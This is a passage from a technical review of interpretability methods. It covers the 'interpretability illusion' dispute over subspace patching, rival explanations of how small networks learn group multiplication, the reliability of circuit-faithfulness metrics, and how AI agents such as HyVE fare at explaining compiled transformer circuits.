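Two further experiments make it hard to believe that the MLP was doing something subtle. In one, the researchers generated an MLP with random weights, ran DAS on its activations and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This patch reduced the logit difference even more than the original one had. As with the random models that yielded presentable feature labels, a result that also appears with random weights can't be evidence of what the model learned in training. In the other experiment, they let DAS use 100 dimensions of the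 real MLP in case one was too few. The patch then reduced the logit difference by 62%, more than it had with one dimension, but the reduction was only 17% when they patched the disconnected and connected parts of those dimensions separately.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP reads from the stream, so its activations tend to vary with whatever the stream carries, and its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream. Both properties hold whether or not the MLP takes part in the task. The argument is partly heuristic, and they demonstrated the effect in only two settings.

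### Changing a fact and finding it

The second setting was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The researchers took 40 pairs of facts that the model knew, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP that, when patched, would make the model give the second fact's answer to the first fact's prompt. The patches very often succeeded, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and replacing the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing.

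This is also a reason not to treat a successful fact edit as evidence of where the model stored the fact. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues, overwrites a fact by making a small change (a rank-one update) to one MLP's output matrix. Hase and colleagues had already found that such edits also work in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues then showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention on a single direction. Without its disconnected part, that intervention had a rewrite score below 0.001, where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer. The edit's use of a dormant pathway is not a problem for someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

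### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check rules out good directions, that the phenomenon is ordinary geometry, and that the experiments are weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues argue against the check using a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built. The network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x again. The third unit seems to carry the signal, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output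 is also 5. Makelov and colleagues call the third unit's direction faithful and the other illusory. Wu and colleagues apply the check to the faithful direction and find that only 20% of its effect remains, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This number depends on the length of the vector used in the patch. Wu and colleagues remove the nullspace part of the direction and patch with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a patch along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, and the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss worse, but under the patching formula it reduces the loss.

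But the illusory direction passes the check too. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so removing the nullspace part from any other direction leaves either that one or nothing. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check can't identify the faithful direction here, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps the two directions' roles. The output of an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions instead of one, so there the check can give different results for different directions.

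The geometric argument is more general. Training does not force the directions along which a network's activations vary across inputs to be orthogonal to the nullspace of the next matrix, so a direction that the model uses may have a large component in that nullspace. Wu and colleagues agree that cases like the layer-8 MLP will be common, but they regard them as discoveries about distributed representations. They consider x − x + x one legitimate description of what the toy network computes when it copies its input.

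Makelov and colleagues had considered that the MLP might contain two real signals for name order that cancel, and that patching one direction would separate them. They thought it more likely that the MLP takes no part, because strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly, the effect persists with random weights, and by the same reasoning nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would be part of the circuit. They also concede that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and that their conclusion assumes heads and MLPs are sensible units. If researchers could group the MLP with the S-inhibition heads, the case for an illusion would be much weaker.

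On the experiments, Wu and colleagues point to the last column of the table, where the patch in the MLP produced the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They would read this as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups agree on the facts. They also object to the fractional measure, because a model that shifts from 50.5% to 50.25% confidence has lost half its logit difference without changing its behaviour. This is true, but GPT-2 did not start near 50%. Its logit difference averaged about 3.3 on the test sentences, which is odds of about 27 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. A fall of 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. The answer is the same, but the change is large, and when several components share a signal, any one of them may be unable to reverse the answer alone. Measuring accuracy would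 have protected a researcher here, but in the factual-recall experiment the spurious patches often reversed the answer.

Wu and colleagues' best criticism is that each direction in that experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so DAS only had to find some way of producing one particular answer. Its success is therefore unsurprising, and the direction would probably not work for other facts. The criticism does not apply to the indirect-object result, which used new names and a new template. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov and colleagues as an author of the peer-reviewed version of their paper. In that version, they keep the term "illusion" but add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

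Both sides thus accept that patching can produce an effect in this way, that this will happen often, that name order travels mainly through the residual stream, and that DAS can find directions the model uses. They still disagree, partly about what a successful patch is supposed to establish. The layer-8 MLP could pass name order to the name movers if something pushed its activations into an unusual state, but the evidence is against it doing so when GPT-2 completes a sentence. It is fair to call it an illusion when someone infers from the patch that the MLP does this, but misleading to call the direction itself an illusion.

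### Comparing the part with the whole

A simpler control avoids most of the argument about nullspaces. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) begins with an oddity in published results, where patching one learned part of an activation often affects the output more than patching all of it. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, DAS's median score is two to three times that of patching the whole state.

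They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the worked example, patching one diagonal moves the output by −1, patching the other moves it by +1, and patching the whole activation moves it by 0. Training with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will select such a part if one exists.

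Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the objective. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, so the correct size of the effect is known. When they trained DAS to make the other run's answer more probable, patching along the direction it learned had a far larger effect than that. When they trained it to match the correct effect instead, the result was close to the correct size, and this held across fourteen models. They conclude that most of the excess comes from the objective, and that a larger learned effect is not in itself stronger evidence.

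By this standard, the layer-8 result looks poor. Patching the whole MLP gives −8% and patching the learned direction gives 46.7%, so the direction's entire effect is excess. The good direction in the residual stream also has some excess, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole stream. Makelov and colleagues computed another residual-stream direction from the name movers' attention, without optimizing it for the effect of a patch, and it reached only 111.5%. This fits Tanyel and Ayvaz's explanation, though a single comparison can't confirm it. Their control shows that the learned direction's effect is not the MLP's normal contribution, but it doesn't settle whether the MLP contains two signals that cancel or none at all.

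### A causal test that gives the wrong answer

The annotators who read neuron 221 had only correlational evidence, and an intervention might have corrected them. For the layer-8 MLP, the researchers did intervene. They used sentences that differed in one respect and tested the direction on new material, and the output changed as expected. Someone who followed the usual advice to test for causation would still have been misled, because the test measures what the model does in a state that the patch created.

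Makelov and colleagues were not misled. They searched in this MLP because an earlier circuit analysis gave them reason to expect nothing there, and a researcher exploring an unfamiliar model would have no such analysis. The paper therefore shows how researchers could be misled more clearly than it shows that any were. The nearest cases of actual error are inferring a stored fact from a successful edit and ranking methods by the size of their effects. CausalGym, for example, reports that DAS "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute DAS's lead over patching the whole state to excess.

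The studies discussed here do not test whether agents make this mistake. The agents of Haklay and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues study whole components, and the agent of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando starts from features supplied by an autoencoder. None of them runs a search like DAS and then has to decide whether to believe the result. An agent that skips interventions, or mistakes a correlated signal for a cause, makes a different mistake, because it has not run the subspace patching that gives the misleading result.

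Agents would probably be vulnerable to this error. Committing to a prediction in advance, as HyVE does, would not protect them. If HyVE predicted that patching the MLP direction would reduce the preference for the right name, the experiment would confirm the prediction even though the model does not use that direction. An agent could also run DAS in every layer, faster than a person could, and report the directions with the largest effects, which would favour spurious ones.

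A test using the layer-8 MLP would be easy to run. An evaluator could give an agent DAS and the direction with the 46.7% effect, and ask whether the MLP carries name order. An agent that patched the whole MLP before answering would find that the effect is −8%. Giving the same task to researchers who don't know the paper would provide a human error rate, which most of these comparisons lack.

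## An explanation of group multiplication that was later replaced

The earlier circuit analysis that made Makelov and colleagues cautious could itself have been wrong. The clearest documented case of researchers replacing another team's explanation involves networks much smaller than GPT-2. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams published different explanations of how a network with one hidden layer multiplies the elements of a mathematical group. Unlike researchers studying a language model, they could run every possible input, and they were studying a task that mathematicians had long understood.

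### Addition on a clock

The simplest version of the task is addition on a clock with n hours. If n is 12, then 9 + 5 = 2. The network receives a and b and gives a score to every possible answer c. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found that a network trained on a 113-hour clock produces scores of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

added up over several whole numbers k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and c = a + b always makes it so. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the right answer to 9 + 5 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. If the network adds the cosine for k = 5, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer only 1, so several values of k make the right answer stand out.

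Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, saw this as a special case of a more general procedure. Adding two numbers of hours on a clock amounts to turning the hand twice. A 2×2 matrix can describe each turn, and multiplying the two matrices gives the matrix for the combined turn. The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which for a turn is twice the cosine of the angle. The formula above is therefore half the trace of a product of three matrices, one for a, one for b and one that undoes c.

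A *group* is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, in which multiplying two rearrangements (*permutations*) means carrying out one after the other. Unlike on a clock, the order matters. A *representation* ρ gives each element of a group a matrix, such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works as follows:

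1. It looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c = ab, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

### The evidence for matrix multiplication

Their main test case was a network with 128 neurons, trained on the permutations of five objects. Two representations mattered. The *sign* representation is a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The *standard* representation uses 4×4 matrices. Traces from these two alone accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with an approximation built from these traces, the network's test loss fell by 70%.

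Inside the network, the same two representations made up almost all of the embeddings (the tables through which it reads a and b) and 94% of the output weights. The researchers could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from the hidden layer's activations with almost no error. Removing the part of the activations that corresponds to the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.79). Removing the parts that correspond to ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. The researchers then found similar patterns for six other groups and in small transformers.

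Although this evidence is extensive and includes interventions, none of it shows the network carrying out step 2. The researchers worked out explicitly how neurons could do it only for the sign representation, where multiplying matrices means multiplying +1 and −1. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for 11.3% of the variance, and ρ(a) and ρ(b) for 76.7%.

### Sorting permutations instead

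Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it does something else. Their explanation uses *cosets*. Take the 24 orderings of the numbers 1 to 4. Six of them leave 4 in last place, and carrying out any two of these six in succession also leaves it there, so the six form a smaller group inside the larger one, a *subgroup*. Swapping the first and last entries in each of the six gives the orderings that begin with 4:

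4123, 4132, 4213, 4231, 4312, 4321.

These six orderings are a coset of the subgroup, a copy of it shifted by one fixed element. The subgroup has four cosets, one for each place 4 can occupy, and together they cover all 24 orderings.

With five objects, a neuron can use cosets to test whether the product of two permutations moves, say, item 1 to place 5. The product does this exactly when the first permutation moves item 1 to some place m and the second moves the contents of place m to place 5. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on whether its m is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on its own m. The two contributions cancel only if the values of m match. The neuron applies a ReLU, which passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the negative sums.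 If either neuron is active, it rules out every answer that moves item 1 to place 5. Five items and five places give 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any permutation without multiplying a matrix.

Stander and colleagues noticed the pattern when they plotted the neurons' inputs and saw only a few distinct values. They then searched all 156 subgroups of the group for the one that best fitted each neuron. In the great majority of neurons across 228 networks, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. In the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects, they removed every neuron that did not fit the pattern, and 126 of the networks lost no accuracy.

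### Why the first evidence could not decide

The coset account also predicts most of the evidence for the first account. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix equals the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus one. The number of items that abc⁻¹ leaves in place is the number that ab and c send to the same place, which is also how many of the 25 tests ab and c both pass. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce the same scores as one that computes traces, apart from a constant. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

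The findings inside the network have a similar explanation. Contributions such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which depend only on where one item goes and add up to zero, lie entirely within the standard representation, so an embedding made of them will look like a table of standard matrices. Recovering ρ(ab) from the hidden layer doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because the answers to the 25 tests are the entries of a 5×5 permutation matrix, and the standard matrix is that matrix with one redundant dimension removed. The ablations would have succeeded under either account, since both depend on the same activations.

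A *just-so story* is an account that fits the observations but that nobody has tested against its rivals. Chughtai and colleagues' account was one in this sense, although they had tested whether the pattern could be noise. Deciding between the two accounts required observations for which their predictions differ. Stander and colleagues found, for instance, that the output weights of neurons tied to the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons tied to different cosets of the same general type, the average was −0.2%, even though these neurons often share a representation. The matrix account does not explain this difference. Stander and colleagues also looked for evidence that the network multiplies matrices and found it only for the sign representation.

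They also changed the networks in ways that should either damage a coset circuit or leave it intact, and the results matched their expectations. But these tests were not decisive either. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained on a 53-hour clock. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

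| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, 53-hour clock (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs to the neurons | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
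| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The networks on the clock had less training, so their results are noisier, but every change moves performance in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially telling because the loss fell, which the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and in their account the first term cancels across neurons. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, whether or not the network uses cosets.

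The researchers who showed that the evidence for the first account also fitted a rival account then relied on interventions that a network without cosets would pass too. These interventions had some value because they could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to confirm it. AI agents also write validation plans that don't test their hypotheses.

### A third account, with a proof

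Wu and colleagues found that both earlier groups had described the neurons correctly. Every network they examined had neurons that were constant on cosets and that each belonged to a single representation. The earlier accounts had not explained how the neurons work together.

The missing structure is easiest to picture for permutations of four objects. Put the objects at the corners of a tetrahedron centred on the origin. Every permutation of the corners is then a rotation or reflection of space, which a 3×3 matrix can describe. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle in this way a *ρ-set*, and they found a tetrahedron of this kind directly in a network's weights. For five objects and the standard representation, the ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. In their account, there is a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from the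 set, and together these neurons give an answer z to the inputs x and y the score

−Σ **b**·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)**b′** × ReLU[**a**·(**b** − **b′**)],

where **a** is a fixed vector and the sum runs over all the pairs. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and the matrix leaves **b′** where it is. The pairs in which **b** and **b′** are the same vector would then count most heavily against z, but for those pairs the bracket is zero. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some **b′** onto a different vector **b**, and those pairs can count against z because their brackets need not be zero.

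The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer outscores the others by the same margin for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to turn their explanation into a proof about accuracy. Their program takes a network's weights and a description of its ρ-sets and builds an idealized network that follows the description exactly. One run of the idealized network gives the margin. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must give the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the description is wrong, though it may be weaker.

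The proof gives a lower bound on the share of all 14,400 input pairs that the network gets right. Running every pair would give the exact figure, which was 100% on average, but would take about three times as long (2.20 seconds instead of 0.75). The time saved matters only as evidence that the explanation captures real structure, since an explanation that didn't could not replace the exhaustive check. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks where the proof failed do depart from the explanation, for example because the vector **a** varies from neuron to neuron. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

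A proof based on the coset account gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network, but this does not refute the account. Wu and colleagues had to formalize an informal explanation, and they concede that they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary where it left something open. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of 0% could mean that the explanation is wrong, incomplete or badly formalized.

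### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers who study circuits in language models seldom have such proofs. They usually report a *faithfulness* score, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues obtained by ablating every head outside the indirect-object circuit. This score depends on which heads are in the circuit and at which positions in the sentence, but not on what the researchers think the heads do. If Wang and colleagues had kept the same heads and positions but swapped their descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads, the circuit would still have scored 87%.

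The score also changes with the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied how it was tested. (Chughtai had led the first study of group multiplication.) Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This leaves in place every connection between two heads of the circuit, including those that play no part in their account. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model does. They consider this test the closest match to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they replaced activations with values from a single other sentence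 instead of an average over many.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first and then dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The average can also look good when the match is poor on every sentence, as in this example. In the real data, scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

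Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Setting activations to zero destroys even the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes must include whatever supplies that information. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on two tiny transformers whose programs people had written by hand. Three automatic search methods had seemed unable to recover the known circuits, but all three recovered them perfectly once the search and the answer key were based on the same type of ablation. The scores also changed with the number of sentences in the average, which has no such justification. The seven earlier studies they surveyed all used different procedures, so readers can't compare the published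 scores directly.

A score also has to be compared with something. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) put six published circuits through three strict statistical tests. Under the first, the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about half the time. Under the second, when the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model. Under the third, removing any connection from the circuit should affect performance more than removing one added to it at random.

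Two circuits that programmers had built into models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, the one that continues repeated text passed two tests, and the one that completes Python documentation passed a single test. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Passing either of the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

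The indirect-object and year circuits failed, but they were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections. They also contained unnecessary parts, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and 50% from the second with little effect on faithfulness. These failures mostly concern whether the list of components is complete and contains nothing unnecessary, and even a perfect list would not establish what each component does.

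### Accounts that pass the tests together

Further observation eventually distinguished between the accounts of the group networks, but this may not always be possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the network. The accepted criteria therefore do not single out one explanation, a problem called *non-identifiability*.

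The function "exactly one of p and q is true" shows how this can happen. One procedure checks that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Another checks for "p but not q" and for "q but not p", and accepts either. The two always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. To explain a network, a researcher has to identify which steps occur, and Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm can pass causal tests of those steps. Their networks are tiny, and a larger task with more varied inputs might rule out more of the alternatives. But it would also have far more candidates, too many to list, so a researcher who found one explanation that passes could not know how many others would.

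*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to test the whole account and not just the list of components. For every component, the account implies that certain inputs are interchangeable. If a head only detects which name occurs twice, replacing its activation on one sentence with its activation on another that repeats the same name should not hurt performance. The researcher makes all such replacements at once, and uses activations from random inputs for the components that are irrelevant according to the account. If the model's performance falls, the account is incomplete or contains an error. Miller and colleagues note that the full method requires separating every path through a network, which is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

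A wrong account can pass this test too, if its omissions cancel. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3. The mechanism that the account describes contributes 3, a second mechanism that it misses contributes 1, and an inhibiting component that it also misses contributes −1. Scrubbing replaces the last two with activations from random sentences, which favour neither name on average. The logit difference is still 3, so the account seems complete although it misses two of the three parts. The negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit could have this effect, because they lower the score of the right name. An account that left them out could also leave out some useful heads without lowering the total. Testing the missing mechanisms separately would reveal the problem, but the researcher would first have to suspect that they exist.

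### When an approximation is enough

Some of these accounts still have value. Following earlier work, Miller and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any interpretation is an approximation that will miss some of what the model does. Wu and colleagues credit the coset account with real observations and a partial explanation, although their proof gives it a score of zero. The formula of Chughtai and colleagues predicts the output scores well, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict the network's output.

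How good an approximation is depends on its use, however. Chughtai and colleagues also wanted to predict what different networks would learn, and the same formula fails at this. Permutations of five objects have two representations by 4×4 matrices, the standard one and a variant that also tracks the sign. Chughtai and colleagues thought that a representation's complexity depended on the size of its matrices, so they expected it to be arbitrary which of the two a network learned. But networks learned the standard one far more often, even though the variant performs better for the same total size of weights. In the account of Wu and colleagues, the variant is more complex. Its smallest ρ-set has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons, one for each ordered pair, in a network that has only 128. The smallest for the standard representation has 5 vectors and needs 25 neurons.

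## Agents explaining circuits whose function is known

The dispute over group multiplication took three teams twenty months because nobody knew in advance what the networks had learned. Khan and colleagues avoided this difficulty when they tested the agent HyVE in June 2026. They used networks that other researchers had trained to follow a given program, so they could compare the agent's account of each component with the program step that the component carries out.

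### Programs turned into transformers

The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. One program reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The program first marks each letter as "x" or not, then averages the marks up to the current position.

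The compiler described in *Tracr* (2023) converts such a program into a transformer and puts each step in a known component. Here the first layer's MLP marks the letters, and an attention head in the second layer takes the average. Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to imitate them. The training rewarded right answers and also used activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. When a component in the circuit was patched, the new network had to give the same answer as the compiled network after the same patch. Patching a component outside the circuit had to leave the answer unchanged. For the 16 networks they studied most closely, they continued training until both conditions held on all the validation data.

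The resulting answer key is much more reliable than a published human explanation. It is still incomplete, because the training constrains what each component contributes to the output but not how the component computes that contribution.

Khan and colleagues traced 163 components in 84 circuits back to their program steps. For each component, they wrote a sentence about its role and assigned one of five tags.

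| Tag | What the component does | Kind of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the input at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

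They left out the indirect-object task because an agent might recall the published circuit instead of investigating it, a risk Haklay and colleagues had pointed out.

### What the scores measure

HyVE receives the list of components and a few example inputs and outputs, but not the program or a description of the task. Khan and colleagues ran it with three proprietary models and one open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

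| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tag | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower of the two grades. A partly right role description earned half a point. On a sample of 68 role descriptions, the grades agreed well with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

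The tag accuracies overstate how well the agents identified each component's role, because a component's type already narrows down its tag. Every mapper, combiner and indicator is an MLP, and every aggregator and router is an attention head. Labeling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, without any experiments, gets 104 of the 163 tags right (64%). Qwen's accuracy of 67% is only 3 points higher, and Claude's 79% is 15 points higher.

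A correct description of the whole task is also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, since a capable model can often guess the task from the examples. HyVE's prompt tells the agent to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found. With Gemini, HyVE named the task correctly in 83% of cases, but its role descriptions earned 59% of the available credit.

The score for role descriptions is therefore the most informative, and even the best model lost about two-fifths of the credit on it. The circuits are also easy, since many do something a programmer can write in a few lines.

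### Grounded hypotheses and weak tests

To locate the errors, the researchers rated the agents' steps by hand for 17 components in ten circuits, on a scale from 0 to 2. One rating covered whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94, with 16 of 17 hypotheses fully supported and one partially supported. Qwen averaged 1.41, mostly because it added details it had not observed.

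Two raters, who did not know which model produced each output, then scored each validation plan on whether it would test its hypothesis. The average scores were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen.

Some of the drop from 1.94 probably comes from the scoring. One person rated the hypotheses, while two rated the plans and the researchers kept the lower rating. The two raters agreed only weakly (kappa 0.37). The sample is also too small to rank Gemini, whose plans earned 24 of 34 points, above Claude, whose plans earned 21. GPT-5.4 has a clearer lead with 29 points. Language-model judges who graded the plans for the whole benchmark put the four models in the same order, though GPT-5.4 was one of the judges.

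One of the weaker plans concerns a circuit that marks each word of a message as spam or not. Given "Hi, offer, free", it outputs "not spam, spam, spam". The first layer's MLP checks each word against a list of spam words. An agent observed that this MLP had high, stable activations, which came mostly from a few neurons. It proposed that the MLP detects spam patterns that depend on position by combining features from earlier words. Nothing the agent had observed supported the claim that the MLP uses earlier words. An MLP works on each position separately, so it could use earlier words only if an attention head had brought in information about them.

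The agent planned to patch the MLP's activation at the spam words, set one neuron to its average and check whether performance fell. Performance should fall if the hypothesis is right, but also if the MLP only looks up each word. The experiment can therefore show that the MLP matters, which the agent already knew from HyVE's prompt. To test the claim about earlier words, the agent could have kept "free" in place, replaced "offer" with a harmless word and checked whether the MLP's output at "free" changed. An unchanged output would have counted against the hypothesis.

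The agent made a similar plan for the head that takes the average in the "x" circuit. It proposed to replace the head's output with that output's average value and measure how much less accurate the running fraction became. This tests whether the head is needed, but not which letters it attends to. One of the agents' descriptions of this head wrongly had it attending more to "x" than to other letters. For "c, x, a", equal attention gives (0 + 1 + 0)/3, which is the right answer. Twice as much attention to "x" gives 2/4, which is wrong unless another part of the computation compensates. HyVE has a tool for inspecting attention patterns, so the agent could have checked this directly.

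Some hypotheses can't be tested. An agent studying a circuit that multiplies each number by the length of the sequence proposed that an MLP "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of practically any MLP. The agent then planned to ablate the three most active neurons, but no result could have refuted the claim.

Khan and colleagues conclude that hypothesis generation may not be the main bottleneck and that failures more often arise later, during validation, but their own ablation complicates this. They ran HyVE without the validation stage, using the first hypothesis directly in the final description. Adding validation raised the quality score of the role descriptions from 0.53 to 0.59 with Gemini, from 0.51 to 0.58 with Claude, from 0.45 to 0.46 with GPT-5.4 and from 0.24 to 0.25 with Qwen. Even with the best models, about half of the credit was missing before any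 test, and validation recovered at most a seventh of what was missing. Validation helped more with the description of the whole task, where Gemini gained 14 points.

The hand ratings and the ablation are compatible, because a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. Strong activations at certain words fit many possible roles. Most wrong roles therefore seem to start as reasonable guesses from thin evidence, and the validation stage usually fails to remove them.

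Human researchers have made this mistake at the same step. Stander and colleagues ran interventions to support the coset explanation, but a rival explanation predicted the same results, as with the spam plan. The uninformative test is therefore a shared error under the definition used here. Nobody has given these 84 circuits to people, so we can't compare how often people and agents make this error.

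### Bugs and pipeline rules

A good plan produces evidence only if its code works. The common bugs were arrays of the wrong shape, incorrect calls to library functions, positions shifted by one because the agent forgot the marker at the start of each sequence, and results not stored under the name that HyVE requires. Most of these are ordinary programming mistakes and are weak evidence about whether the model understands circuits. The last is an error only under HyVE's rules.

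The share of working code measures only whether scripts run without an error message. A script that reads the wrong position without crashing counts as a success, and the agent gets no warning that its measurements belong to a different word. We can't tell from Khan and colleagues' figures how often this happens, and such an error may do more damage than a crash.

HyVE's rules can also turn a bug into a wrong conclusion. The agent has five attempts to run its code at each stage, and then must decide from the evidence it has. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" when a result is ambiguous, which is sensible if the experiment worked but may lead it to reject a correct hypothesis if the experiment failed to run properly. The agent must then explain why the hypothesis failed and limit its new proposal accordingly, which would lead it further from the answer. GPT-5.4 was the most exposed to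 this problem. Of the three proprietary models, it left the most components without a supported hypothesis, although its plans were the best, and removing validation lowered its description quality by only 0.01.

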